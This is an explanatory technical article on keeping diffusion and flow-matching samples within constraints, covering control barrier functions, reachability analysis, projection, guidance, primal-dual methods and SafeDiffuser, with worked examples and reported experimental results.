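# Control barrier and reachability filters for diffusion and flow sampling

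## What are a sampling trajectory and a safety filter?

Diffusion models and flow matching models learn from examples and then produce new images, videos, molecules or robot movements that resemble them. Both start from random noise and turn it into a finished output through many small changes. Training makes most outputs look like the examples, but it doesn't make bad outputs impossible. A model that nearly always plans sensible robot movements can still plan one that passes through a wall.

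A safety filter is software that control engineers place between a controller and a machine, such as an aircraft, car or robot. It passes safe commands through unchanged and alters unsafe ones only as much as needed to make them safe. Since about 2023, researchers have also put such filters inside the sampling procedure of generative models, where they correct an output while it is being generated.

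### Sampling as motion

A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, or one point in a 10,000-dimensional space. To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise of varying strength to real pictures, and a neural network learns to estimate the direction of the clean pictures from a noisy picture and its noise strength. To make a new picture, a computer starts at a point of pure noise and takes K short steps, each in the direction the network gives. The step number counts down from K at pure noise to 0 at the finished picture, and the sequence of points is called the sampling trajectory.

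Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, write one step of this procedure as a noisy difference equation, a rule that gives the next point from the current one. With v pointing in the direction in which sampling proceeds, the rule is:

xₖ₋₁ = xₖ + v(xₖ, k)·Δt + gₖ·√Δt·ξₖ

The first addition is the learned drift, which is the network's velocity v at the current point, held for a short time Δt. The second is noise ξₖ, drawn anew from a standard Gaussian distribution at every step and scaled by gₖ, which depends on the step number but not on x. Flow matching is the same rule with gₖ = 0, so the point follows the velocity and the starting noise alone determines where it ends up.

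*Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers* (2025) treats the two kinds of sampler as standard numerical methods for solving an equation of motion. The stochastic sampler uses the Euler–Maruyama method, which adds random noise at each step, and the deterministic sampler uses the plain Euler method, which adds none. As *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains, in the idealised continuous case the two processes have the same distribution at every moment, although individual paths differ. In practice, the noise helps a sampler produce reasonable outputs even when its network is imperfectly trained.

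In a sampler, the noise ξₖ comes from the computer's own random number generator, so the software can draw it first and then choose a correction based on its value. Gadginmath and colleagues build their method on this order of events. Noise is usually harder for a safety filter to handle, since a drone, for example, cannot measure a gust before it arrives.

### The barrier condition

Control theory describes a machine by its state, which changes partly by itself and partly because of an input that somebody chooses. A sampler fits this description once it has an input, so the filter adds a correction u to the drift:

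xₖ₋₁ = xₖ + [v(xₖ, k) + uₖ]·Δt + gₖ·√Δt·ξₖ

With u = 0 the model runs exactly as its makers trained it, and the filter needs no retraining.

The allowed set C contains every output that satisfies the constraint. A barrier function h assigns each output x a number that is positive inside C, zero on its edge and negative outside. If a pixel may not be brighter than 0.8, h(x) is 0.8 minus that pixel's brightness. If a point must stay out of a disc of radius r, h(x) can be the squared distance from the point to the disc's centre, minus r².

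What an engineer wants from the filter is invariance, meaning that a trajectory which starts in C never leaves it. One could ask for this only at the edge, by forbidding any step that lowers h when h is zero. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, points out why engineers do not do so: the system could then approach the edge at full speed. The usual condition also acts further in, and limits how fast h may fall:

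h(xₖ₋₁) ≥ (1 − αΔt)·h(xₖ)

The constant α is positive, and αΔt must not exceed 1. If h is zero or more now, the right-hand side is also zero or more, so h remains zero or more after this step and, by the same reasoning, after each later step. With αΔt = 0.2, each step can reduce the remaining margin by at most a fifth, so ten steps at that limit leave about 11% of the original margin.

A barrier function becomes a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every point of the set, some available correction satisfies this condition. Most of the difficulty is in guaranteeing that such a correction exists. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) write in their tutorial, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, that building a filter from a given CBF is straightforward, but finding a CBF is much harder because no universal formula exists. Samplers add another difficulty because they start from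 pure noise, which is almost never inside the allowed set.

### The smallest correction

Many corrections u may satisfy the barrier condition. The filter applies the smallest one, which is the solution of a quadratic program (QP): minimise ‖u‖² subject to that condition. With a single condition, no solver is needed if h is linear, or nearly linear over one step.

Let x̂ be the point where the model would land without a correction, noise included. The shortfall at that point is

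s = (1 − αΔt)·h(xₖ) − h(x̂)

If s is zero or negative, the step already satisfies the condition and u = 0. If s is positive, the correction has to raise h at the landing point by s. A correction u that lasts for a time Δt raises h by Δt·(∇h·u), where ∇h is the gradient, the direction in which h rises fastest. The condition therefore becomes one linear inequality:

Δt·(∇h·u) ≥ s

Now split u into a part along ∇h and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes u longer and does nothing for h, so the shortest solution has no such part. What is left is a multiple of the gradient that just meets the requirement:

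u = [s / (Δt·‖∇h‖²)]·∇h

In a one-dimensional example with h(x) = x, the allowed set is x ≥ 0. Suppose the point is at x = 0.2, the model's velocity is −1, there is no noise, Δt = 0.1 and α = 2. The unfiltered step lands at 0.1, which is still inside the allowed set. But the condition requires at least (1 − 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.16, so the step falls short by 0.06. Since the gradient is 1, the filter adds 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6 to the velocity, changing it from −1 to −0.4.

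If the proposed velocity stays at −1, the unfiltered point reaches zero on the second step and −0.1 on the third. The filtered point moves through 0.16, 0.128 and 0.102, approaching zero without crossing it. The filter does nothing further from the edge. Here the condition permits any velocity of at least −2x, so a proposal of −1 passes unchanged when x is at least 0.5. A larger α makes the first correction later and sharper. At α = 10, where αΔt reaches 1, the condition requires only that the next point lie in the set.

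When h is curved, the linear inequality only approximates the true condition, so a step that satisfies the inequality can slightly violate the condition. When several constraints interact, the single formula no longer suffices and the filter has to solve the QP numerically.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

A filter that checks only the next step may not detect danger until no safe step remains. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic problem of safety-critical control is that an action can break no constraint now and still lead to a state where disaster is certain. Derajić illustrates this with braking distance. A car that drives toward a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared needs v²/(2·5) = 10 metres to stop. When the car is 8 metres from the wall, a barrier function equal to the distance is 8, well above zero, but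 the driver can no longer prevent the crash.

So the distance to the wall is a barrier function for the car but not a control barrier function, because the brake pedal changes the speed now and the position only later. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha et al., 2026) deals with robots of this type, where the input first affects a position-based h two time steps ahead. It uses high-order CBFs, which constrain the speed of approach as well as the distance.

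Reachability analysis computes the states from which failure cannot be avoided. The failure set contains the states that must never occur, here all states with h(x) < 0. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur from x onward under the best possible corrections. While the car moves toward the wall, V is its distance from the wall minus its braking distance. At 8 metres, V is −2 because the car needs 10 metres to stop even under full braking.

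In most problems nobody can write V down by hand, and engineers compute it from a recursive rule, the safety Bellman equation. Let f(x, u) be the next state if the machine is in x and receives the input u. Then:

V(x) = min{ h(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u)) }

The value of a state is the smaller of its current margin and the best value it can reach in one step. A solver can start with V = h and apply this rule repeatedly until the values stop changing. The first pass lowers the value of states that must fail one step later, the second does the same for states that must fail within two steps, and so on outward from the failure set.

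At the end of the computation, every state with V(x) < 0 leads to failure whatever the controller does. These states form the backward reachable tube of the failure set, and the remaining states, those with V(x) ≥ 0, form the maximal safe set. Wang and colleagues computed the safe set for a model car with five state variables on a race track, and found that it shrinks inward from the track's edge as the speed rises. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit for computation on a grid at about six variables.

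For a sampler, looking ahead matters mainly when the size of the correction is capped. Without a cap, the filter can hold any point inside the allowed set, so V equals h and looking ahead adds nothing. But large corrections pull an output away from what the model learned, which is a good reason to cap them. With a cap, a sample inside the allowed set may be unable to stay there, like a car that can't brake in time.

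Suppose, in the one-dimensional example, that the model proposes −1 at every step and the correction may not exceed 0.5. The point then falls by at least 0.05 per step. At x = 0.15 with four steps left, the point is still inside the allowed set, but the sample will fail because the best possible output is −0.05. A sampler stops after a known number of steps, so its value function depends on the number of steps left, k, as well as the point. In this example, V(x, k) = x − 0.05k.

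### How the two tools fit together

Barrier functions and reachability both describe the states from which a system can avoid failure. When a valid CBF certifies a state, it guarantees that corrections exist to keep the system out of failure from then on. By the definition of V, such a state has V(x) ≥ 0. A valid CBF can therefore certify at most the maximal safe set, as Derajić states.

A CBF often certifies fewer safe states than V. If an engineer designs the car's CBF assuming half the actual braking power, the CBF is valid but requires 20 metres of room at 10 metres per second, when 10 metres would be enough. It therefore excludes the safe states between those two distances. A CBF is easier to obtain than V because many valid CBFs exist for one problem, while V is unique.

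Conversely, a value function can serve as a barrier. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) notes that V is a valid CBF for the maximal safe set if it is continuously differentiable. Derajić calls it only a "candidate" because value functions often have kinks where no gradient exists.

The classic reachability filter does nothing until V reaches zero, then hands full control to an emergency policy. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as jittery, since the system can switch back and forth at the boundary. A CBF filter tends to start earlier and correct more gently.

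Oh and colleagues had 83 people drive in a car-racing simulator to compare a switching filter with a gentler CBF-type filter that used a learned value function. Drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction with the CBF-type filter, which was at least as robust. These findings concern human drivers, but the choice of filter can also matter in sampling, because an abrupt late correction and a series of small early ones can lead to different outputs.

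### Denoising time and execution time

When a generative model produces a robot's plan, there are two kinds of time to track, denoising time and execution time. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a planner that represents a whole plan as a table, with a column of states and actions for each future moment, and denoises all the columns together. Denoising time is measured in the rounds of refinement that turn a noisy table into a clean one, while execution time is measured in the moments of the plan, which the robot carries out afterward.

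If a plan has 50 moments and the sampler takes 20 steps, the sampler produces 1,000 states, but the robot is meant to visit at most the 50 in the finished plan. The planned position for moment 30 can safely jump across an obstacle from one denoising step to the next, because the robot never makes that move. If the finished plan has the same jump between moments 30 and 31, a robot following it will hit the obstacle.

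A barrier condition in denoising time therefore controls a sequence of drafts. It can ensure that the last draft satisfies h(x) ≥ 0, and if h covers every column of the table, each planned position is clear of the obstacle. But the robot may be unable to move from one position to the next, because the correction u can change a draft in any direction, regardless of the robot's inertia and motor limits. Jang and colleagues warn that corrections during sampling can produce plans whose positions are all safe but which the robot cannot follow. Images don't have this problem because they are finished after the last denoising step, with no motion to carry out.

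### Constraints with a formula and constraints of meaning

Every step so far assumes that someone can write down h. This is easy for a wall, a joint limit or a maximum speed, because the quantity, such as a distance or an angle, has a known gradient and engineers who measure it will agree on its value. Content rules are harder to express this way because no formula over an image's pixels gives its distance to "violent", and people disagree about which images count as violent.

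The same difficulty arises in robotics. *CSF* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) observes that kicking a ball and kicking a nearby person can require nearly the same body movement. Joint angles and forces therefore do not distinguish the two cases, and the filter also needs information about who or what is in front of the robot. *Human-AI Safety* gives an example from conversation, in which an assistant should change its wording in advance to specify a microwave-safe bowl, because the accident would happen in someone's kitchen after the reply has ended.

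Filtering for meaning therefore requires a substitute for h. One option is a neural network that scores outputs for the forbidden quality. Yang and colleagues instead use the motion generator to produce one safe and one unsafe reference movement for each rule, then measure how far the current movement has gone from the safe one toward the unsafe one. This measure is linear, and the closed-form correction works on it as well as it does on a wall. The algebra of invariance holds for any function used as h, so a filter can keep h above zero at every step and still let through a violent picture if the network that computes h scores it as harmless.

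## How do existing methods hold samples to a constraint?

Rejection sampling can hold a model to any constraint whose function h can be computed, without changing the sampler. The user runs the model, computes h for the finished output x, and keeps x if h(x) ≥ 0. Otherwise, they discard it and run the model again. People look for alternatives mainly because this can take far too many runs. The alternatives all change how the model samples, as barrier filters do, and each loses some advantage of rejection sampling.

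### Rejection

Let p(x) be the unmodified model's probability density at x, and ρ the share of its outputs that lie in the allowed set. The accepted outputs then have density p(x)/ρ inside the allowed set and zero outside it. Dividing by ρ doesn't change the relative odds of allowed outputs, so if a model draws twice as many cats as dogs among its allowed pictures, rejection keeps that ratio. This makes rejection the natural standard for judging other methods. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, 2026) used accepted samples as the ground truth when comparing constrained samplers on two-dimensional problems.

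Each run succeeds with probability ρ, so one accepted output takes 1/ρ runs on average. At ρ = 0.5 that is two runs, and the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in a thousand. At ρ = 0.0001 it is 10,000 runs, or nearly three hours at one second per run. The wait is also unpredictable. After 10,000 runs there is still a 37% chance of having no accepted output, and a 99% chance of getting one takes about 46,000 runs.

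Rejection only requires checking whether each output satisfies the constraint, so it works even when h has no gradient. It fails when the constraint is an equation, such as a total mass that must equal a given number. A model with continuous outputs almost never satisfies such an equation exactly, so ρ is zero. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe therefore accepted samples within a small tolerance and moved them closer to satisfying the constraint with a few gradient steps.

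### Soft guidance

Guidance adds a push toward allowed outputs at every step. In classifier guidance, a second network c(x, k) estimates the chance that a noisy draft x belongs to an allowed output, and the sampler follows its gradient:

xₖ₋₁ = xₖ + [v(xₖ, k) + w·∇log c(xₖ, k)]·Δt + gₖ·√Δt·ξₖ

The number w sets the strength of the push. Reward guidance has the same form, with the gradient of a reward score in place of ∇log c. Classifier-free guidance needs no second network. Its model learns to denoise both with and without a description of the desired output, and the sampler amplifies the difference between the two predicted velocities.

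Guidance makes an allowed output more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because the formula doesn't check whether the push is large enough. In the earlier one-dimensional example, suppose the allowed set is x ≥ 0, the model velocity is −1 and Δt = 0.1. A constant push of 0.5 leaves a net velocity of −0.5, so a point that starts at 0.2 crosses the edge on the fifth step. A larger w would have kept the point in the allowed set, but would also have moved other samples that were never at risk of leaving it.

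In *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of porous material in which a given share of the pixels had to be dark. When they relied on the prompt alone to set this target, 68.4% of the pictures missed it by more than 10%. A sampler can instead push samples toward the constraint. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe use Bayes' theorem to derive the correct push, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the success probability π(x, k), scaled by the noise strength. In the continuous limit, this push gives the same distribution as rejection. Real classifiers only approximate π, however, and Zampini and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that off-the-shelf classifiers give inaccurate gradients early in sampling because they were trained on clean pictures, not heavily noisy ones.

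The gradient is less useful for hard constraints. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe point out that as the tolerance around an equation shrinks, the gradient becomes unstable and is informative only very close to the allowed set. Following the gradient can also move samples away from realistic outputs, a problem that *Denoising as Projection* (2026) calls off-manifold drift.

Engineers combine guidance with rejection, and *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026) describes guidance methods as relying heavily on rejection. If guidance raises the share of allowed outputs from 0.0001 to 0.1, the average number of runs per allowed output falls from 10,000 to ten. Every accepted output satisfies the constraint, but accepted outputs follow the guided model's distribution, which can differ from the original model's.

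### Projection

Projection moves a point that lands outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside. If x̂ is the landing point of the unmodified step, the rule is:

xₖ₋₁ = P(x̂), where P(x̂) is the point y in C that minimises ‖y − x̂‖²

If the computer can find the nearest allowed point, projecting the final output onto it satisfies the constraint with certainty in a single run, but it distorts the distribution. Suppose a model's outputs follow a standard bell curve around zero and the allowed set is x ≥ 0. Rejection returns the right half of the curve. Projection also keeps the right half, but it moves every negative output to exactly zero, so half of all outputs are identical. The unmodified model gives the value zero no probability, so the KL divergence of the projected distribution from the model's is infinite.

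Projecting only the finished output also ignores what real data look like, as Zampini and colleagues note. Projecting at every step lets the network adapt the rest of the picture to each correction. But most drafts are largely noise, while the allowed set consists of clean samples, as Liang, Sun and Samaddar (2025) observe in *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation*. Forcing a noisy draft into that set can disrupt the motion that the network learned. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe add that repeated projection can draw samples toward a few nearby allowed points, so that whole kinds of output disappear.

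One remedy is to correct a prediction of the finished output instead of the draft. Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching*, do this for models that generate solutions of partial differential equations, the equations for quantities such as heat and fluid flow. Their constraints are equations h(u) = 0, for example that the solution begins from a given state and conserves mass. Each sampling step has three parts:

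1. The sampler runs the flow to the end with a cheap approximation, which gives a predicted output u.
2. It corrects the prediction to u − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹h(u), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the constraints.
3. It goes back along the straight line between the starting noise and the corrected prediction, to the point where the next step begins.

After the last step, a projection repeats the correction until the error is negligible. Each correction inverts a matrix with only as many rows as there are constraints, so for a small, fixed number of constraints, the computation per correction grows in proportion to the output size.

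Utkarsh and colleagues tested the method on five problems, using one pretrained model for each equation, and it met every constraint to numerical precision. The largest gain came on Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, with the initial state fixed. Over 512 samples, the squared error of the average solution was 0.0005, against 0.137 for the unmodified model. That gap exaggerates the benefit because the unmodified model was not given the initial state. D-Flow, which adjusts the starting noise by gradient descent, was given the initial state and still had an error of 0.100. When the team fixed the boundary values instead, D-Flow had the smaller error, 0.0022 against 0.0034, but it violated the boundary condition. The method handles only equations, so it does not cover inequalities such as staying at least a metre from a wall.

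Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe found that correcting the prediction can move it outside the range of realistic outputs. In their tests on a chaotic wave equation, it produced solutions with sudden jumps. They instead search for a change to the noisy draft that makes its denoised version satisfy the constraint, then add fresh noise and repeat. The corrected output stays closer to realistic data because the network produces it, and the fresh noise prevents samples from collapsing onto a few points. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe prove that an ideal version of this loop converges to the correct constrained distribution at each noise level. The practical version replaces a random draw with a single best guess, which leaves a bias that more repetitions can't remove.

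Image models raise another difficulty. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed code z, and a decoder D turns the finished code into pixels, so a rule about pixels has no simple formula in z. Zampini and colleagues decode each draft, measure the violation in pixels and send the gradient back through the decoder. If z′ is the code after an ordinary step, the corrected code is the y that minimises

(violation of D(y)) + (1/2λ)·‖D(y) − D(z′)‖²

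The second term keeps the new picture close to the old one, and λ sets the balance.

With this method, the share of porous-material pictures that missed the target by more than 10% fell from 68.4% to zero. Picture quality fell slightly, with the Fréchet inception distance (FID) rising from 10.8 to 13.5. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower value means a closer match. Plain projection in pixel space also met the target every time, but its FID was 30.7, partly because the pixel-space model handles large pictures less well even without a constraint.

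Zampini and colleagues credit the perfect score to a guarantee for convex sets, which contain the line segment between any two of their points. The set of pictures with exactly K dark pixels is not convex. If a pixel is dark when its value is below zero, the two-pixel pictures (−1, 1) and (1, −1) each have one dark pixel, but their midpoint (0, 0) has none. The measured result is still valid, because the computer can find the nearest picture in this set by sorting the pixels by value.

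They also applied the method to cases where h has no formula. To design materials that deform in a prescribed way, they ran an engineering simulator on ten slightly altered copies of each shape and estimated a gradient from the results. Five corrections with this gradient took about two and a half minutes and left an error of 1.4, compared with 6.4 for the best earlier method. In a copyright test, a classifier judged whether a picture showed Mickey Mouse. The character appeared in 33% of pictures from the prompted model and in 10% after correction. The team attributes the remaining cases to classifier errors.

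A more recent method, *MintFlow* (2026), intervenes less often. It makes the smallest change to an intermediate state that will let the unmodified flow finish in the allowed set. It chooses when to intervene so as to keep that change from growing by the time the flow reaches the output.

### Penalties and multipliers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, compare projection with two methods that never solve for a nearest point. They look for the distribution q with the smallest KL divergence from the model's distribution p, among those for which the *average* of h is at least zero. The primal-dual version pushes samples along the gradient of h with a strength λ, called a multiplier, and adjusts λ as sampling proceeds:

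xₖ₋₁ = xₖ + [v(xₖ, k) + λₖ·∇h(xₖ)]·Δt + gₖ·√Δt·ξₖ

λₖ₋₁ = max{0, λₖ − η·(average of h over the drafts)}

While the average of h is negative, λ rises and the push gets stronger. Once the average is positive, λ falls. The step resembles guidance, except that its strength changes with the violation instead of being fixed in advance. The augmented Lagrangian version reacts faster. Its push has strength max{0, λ − μ·(average of h)}, where the penalty weight μ grows at every step.

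Zhang and colleagues prove that the primal-dual updates converge to a local optimum as the number of steps goes to infinity. The theorem covers the average, not each sample. If half the plans have h = 1 and the other half h = −1, the average is zero and the constraint holds, although half the plans hit the obstacle. They suggest averaging only the violations, so that safe plans cannot offset unsafe ones. But this quantity has a kink at zero, and their smooth substitute allows offsetting again. For example, half the plans at h = 1.28 and half at h = −0.4 would satisfy it. They state that the method does not guarantee safety for every sample.

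The experiments began with routes through two simulated mazes that contained extra obstacles. In the smaller maze, a plan had 128 moments and the obstacles were straight edges. The comparison included SafeDiffuser, an early barrier filter that solves a QP at each denoising step. These are the averages over ten random layouts:

| Method | Distance from the unmodified plan | Total violation | Seconds per denoising step |
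|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0 | 7.316 | 0.0016 |
| Guidance | 23.96 | 1.109 | 0.0017 |
| SafeDiffuser | 42.81 | 0 | 0.1208 |
| Projection | 10.24 | 0 | 0.0107 |
| Primal-dual | 9.78 | 0.013 | 0.0017 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 9.81 | 0.002 | 0.0018 |

Guidance removed about 85% of the violation. The multiplier methods removed more than 99% in almost the same time, and only SafeDiffuser and projection removed all of it. In the larger maze, with plans of 384 moments and elliptical obstacles, every constrained method moved the plans by a similar distance, between 188 and 200. The primal-dual version left a violation of 0.069 out of 12.4 and took 27% longer per step than the unmodified model, although the overhead given in the paper's text is about 10%. SafeDiffuser took about a hundred times as long per step as the unmodified model, or roughly 100 seconds instead of one for the 456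 steps in each plan.

For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues applied a barrier condition in execution time, requiring h at each planned moment to be at least (1 − α) times h at the moment before. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, computed the action that leads from one planned state to the next. The robot carried out one action and then planned again. In Swimmer, where a joint had a speed limit, projection and SafeDiffuser produced plans with no violations, but the robot's actual violations were 0.61 and 0.65, compared with 1.12 for the unmodified model. The primal-dual plans contained small violations (0.17), but the robot's actual total was only 0.02. Zhang and colleagues argue that their gentler corrections keep plans closer to the expert examples from which the inverse dynamics model learned, so its actions are more accurate. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, projection instead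 led to less actual violation (0.29) than primal-dual (0.43).

Multipliers had the clearest advantage when the obstacle moved. When a rolling ball had to avoid another ball, it violated the constraint 37.7% of the time with the unmodified model, 25.8% with projection, 21.9% with SafeDiffuser and 2.2% with the primal-dual version at α = 0.8. At α = 0.3, the primal-dual rate rose to 10.4%, even though a smaller α is in theory more cautious. Zhang and colleagues say the likely cause is again that stricter plans depart further from the examples.

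How much slower projection is than the primal-dual update depends partly on the solver. In Hopper, projection through a QP took 0.93 seconds per denoising step, more than 300 times as long as the update. In the ball task, where the projection has a closed formula, it took only twice as long.

### Models built for a bounded domain

Another approach builds the constraint into the model before training. Ordinary diffusion training adds noise that can move a point anywhere. If the noise is confined to the allowed set, the reverse process can stay inside it too. Fishman, Klarner and colleagues developed two versions in *Diffusion Models for Constrained Domains* (2023) and tested them on tasks that included modeling protein shapes and robot arm positions.

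The reflected version bounces a point off the edge. If the set is x ≥ 0 and a step would land at −0.03, the point goes to 0.03 instead. *Reflected Schrödinger Bridge for Constrained Generative Modeling* (2024) adds a term to the usual drift and noise in the sampling equation, which acts only at the edge and pushes the point inward. The log-barrier version redefines distance so that the edge is infinitely far away and steps shrink as a point approaches it.

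Both the reflection and log-barrier versions learn a distribution that lies inside the set from the start, so no later correction distorts it. Fishman and colleagues found that reflection often gave better results, though it has fewer theoretical guarantees. Reflections take a lot of computation in high dimensions, and the log-barrier version needs many small steps to be accurate. The larger obstacle for most uses is that each new constraint requires training a new model. This is acceptable when the constraint is fixed, like the range of a pixel's brightness, but not when it changes, as when a robot must avoid a chair that someone has just moved.

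### Projection as a special case of the barrier filter

When αΔt = 1, the barrier condition requires only that the next point lie in the allowed set. The filter then finds the smallest u that satisfies

h(x̂) + Δt·(∇h·u) ≥ 0

The corrected point is y = x̂ + Δt·u, so the smallest u gives the y that is nearest to x̂. Written in terms of y, the condition is h(x̂) + ∇h·(y − x̂) ≥ 0. This describes the allowed set with its edge replaced by a flat one, computed from the value and slope of h at x̂. The minimum-norm filter at αΔt = 1 is therefore projection onto the linearised set. If x̂ lies outside C, the result is

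y = x̂ − [h(x̂)/‖∇h‖²]·∇h

For a single constraint, this is the same formula as the correction that Utkarsh and colleagues apply, which they prove is the projection onto the linearised constraint. They apply it to the predicted output rather than the draft. Because their constraint is an equation, they also correct points with positive h, which a safety filter would leave unchanged.

The linearised set is the same as the allowed set when h is linear, but differs from it when h is curved. For example, if the output must stay in a disc of radius 1, with h(x) = 1 − ‖x‖², and the step lands at distance 2 from the centre, true projection puts the point at distance 1. The formula puts it at 1.25, still outside the disc, and a second application brings it to 1.025. Methods that need exact answers therefore repeat the correction.

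For αΔt below 1, the filter still projects, but onto a set that depends on the current point. When the point is inside C, this set is smaller than C, so the correction starts before the point reaches the edge. In the one-dimensional example, projection lets the point move from 0.2 to 0.1 and then to 0, where it stays, whereas the filter with αΔt = 0.2 slows it from the first step. When the point is outside C, the set is larger than C, and the point has to move only part of the way back. A point at −3 must reach at least −2.4 on the next step, and after ten steps it need only have reached −0.32. So α sets how gradually the filter imposes the constraint, and a point that starts as noise may not reach C before sampling ends.

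Imposing a constraint gradually can move the output further from the original than projection does. In the smaller maze, SafeDiffuser moved plans about four times as far.

### The methods compared

| Method | Guarantee | Training needed | Cost per sample | Effect on the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Every accepted output satisfies the constraint | None | About 1/ρ full runs | None beyond removing forbidden outputs |
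| Soft guidance | None | A classifier, a reward model or a model trained with descriptions | One run, plus a gradient or a second network call per step | Shifts all outputs, including those already allowed |
| Projection at the end | Every output, if the solver finds an allowed point | None | One run and one projection | Piles samples on the edge of the set; may look unrealistic |
| Projection at each step | Every output, if the solver finds an allowed point | None | One run and a projection per step, from a closed formula to a slow QP | Can crowd the edge and lose whole kinds of output |
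| Primal-dual and augmented Lagrangian | The average only, in the limit of many steps | None for the constraint itself | One run and a gradient of h per step | Aims for the smallest KL divergence; leaves small violations |
| Bounded-domain models | Every output, if the sampler keeps each step inside | A new model for each allowed set | One run with reflections or with many small steps | Learned inside the set, so no later correction distorts it |

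## How does a barrier function steer a sample into the allowed set?

An engineer usually switches on a robot's safety filter while the robot is somewhere safe, so the filter only has to keep it there. A sampler starts from random noise, which is almost never in the allowed set. For example, if a plan has 384 waypoints, each the planned state at one moment, and each independently has a 5% chance of starting inside an obstacle, the chance that all of them start outside is about three in a billion. The filter therefore has to bring the plan into the allowed set before sampling ends and keep it there.

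The ordinary barrier condition pushes a sample toward the allowed set but sets no time by which it must arrive, because each step has to remove only a fixed share of the remaining violation. Botteghi, Califano and colleagues (2023) note in *Trajectory Generation, Control, and Safety with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that a barrier condition of this type, applied outside the set, makes trajectories approach the set asymptotically, getting ever closer with no guarantee of arriving. They used the condition only to train a network that classifies each moment of a plan as safe or unsafe, and guided sampling with that network's gradient. Because this guidance doesn't guarantee a safe plan, they generated 64 plans at a time and chose one without collisions.

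### SafeDiffuser

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, put the filter itself into the sampler of Diffuser, the planner that denoises a whole table of future states at once. Each sampling step has four parts:

1. The sampler takes an ordinary denoising step, noise included, from the current plan to a proposed one.
2. The filter divides the change by the step length Δt, which gives a velocity vᵢ for each waypoint yᵢ.
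3. A QP finds the smallest corrections uᵢ with which every waypoint satisfies the barrier condition.
4. The sampler moves the current plan with the velocities vᵢ + uᵢ instead of vᵢ.

The barrier condition in the revised version, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2025, is:

∇h(yᵢ)·(vᵢ + uᵢ) ≥ α·(γ − h(yᵢ))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The right side contains a small positive margin γ, which lets the method meet the deadline. The condition steers h toward γ instead of zero, and the gap γ − h shrinks exponentially. The gap never fully closes, but the waypoint enters the allowed set as soon as the gap is smaller than γ. If a waypoint starts at h = −3, with αΔt = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the gap shrinks from 3.1 to below 0.1 in 16 steps, so the waypoint is inside, whereas with γ = 0 it would still be outside.

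Under the theorem for this version, the finished plan is safe if γ ≥ |γ − h(yᵢ)|·e^(−αN) for every waypoint, where h(yᵢ) is the value in the starting noise and N is the number of denoising steps. The theorem treats denoising as continuous motion, so it describes a sampler with finite steps only approximately. The 2023 version had no margin, and its theorem claimed safety "with almost probability 1". In its maze and walking tests, the worst values of h were below zero by less than a millionth. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to rounding or to motion between steps, but h would also end slightly below zero if it approached zero without reaching it.

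If each waypoint has only one constraint, the QP splits into separate problems, each with the closed-form minimum-norm solution. For several obstacles, Xiao and colleagues give a faster version that considers only the two constraints with the smallest h at each waypoint, because two constraints still allow an exact formula. A correction could then push a waypoint into a third obstacle, which the filter would detect only on the next step. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues) shows that the same construction can cover several robots at once by defining a joint allowed set as the intersection of the individual requirements.

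### Local traps

A plan can satisfy every barrier condition and still be impossible for a robot to follow. Suppose a path should pass above a round obstacle. In the starting noise, waypoint 30 lies above the obstacle and waypoint 31 lies inside it, near the bottom. The filter pushes waypoint 31 out by the shortest route, which is downward. The model's updates would then move it up toward its neighbours, but the obstacle is in the way, and the filter cancels any motion into it. Waypoint 31 stays at the lower edge until sampling ends. Both waypoints are safe, but the robot would have to jump across the obstacle to get from one to the other.

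Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap, which they define as a waypoint that lies exactly on the edge of the allowed set and more than a threshold distance from the previous waypoint. Their basic method, robust-safe, is prone to traps because it applies the full condition from the first step, when the plan is still mostly noise. They developed two variants that apply the full condition later.

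The relaxed-safe variant adds a slack variable r, which lets the QP leave part of the condition unmet at a price. If s is the amount by which h would rise too slowly without a correction, the problem for one waypoint becomes:

minimise ‖u‖² + r² subject to ∇h·u + w·r ≥ s

The solution is u = s·∇h / (‖∇h‖² + w²), so a large weight w makes the correction small. In the maze tests, w was 100 until the last ten steps and then zero. With a gradient of length 1, a weight of 100 makes the correction about 10,000 times smaller, so the filter has almost no effect until those last ten steps.

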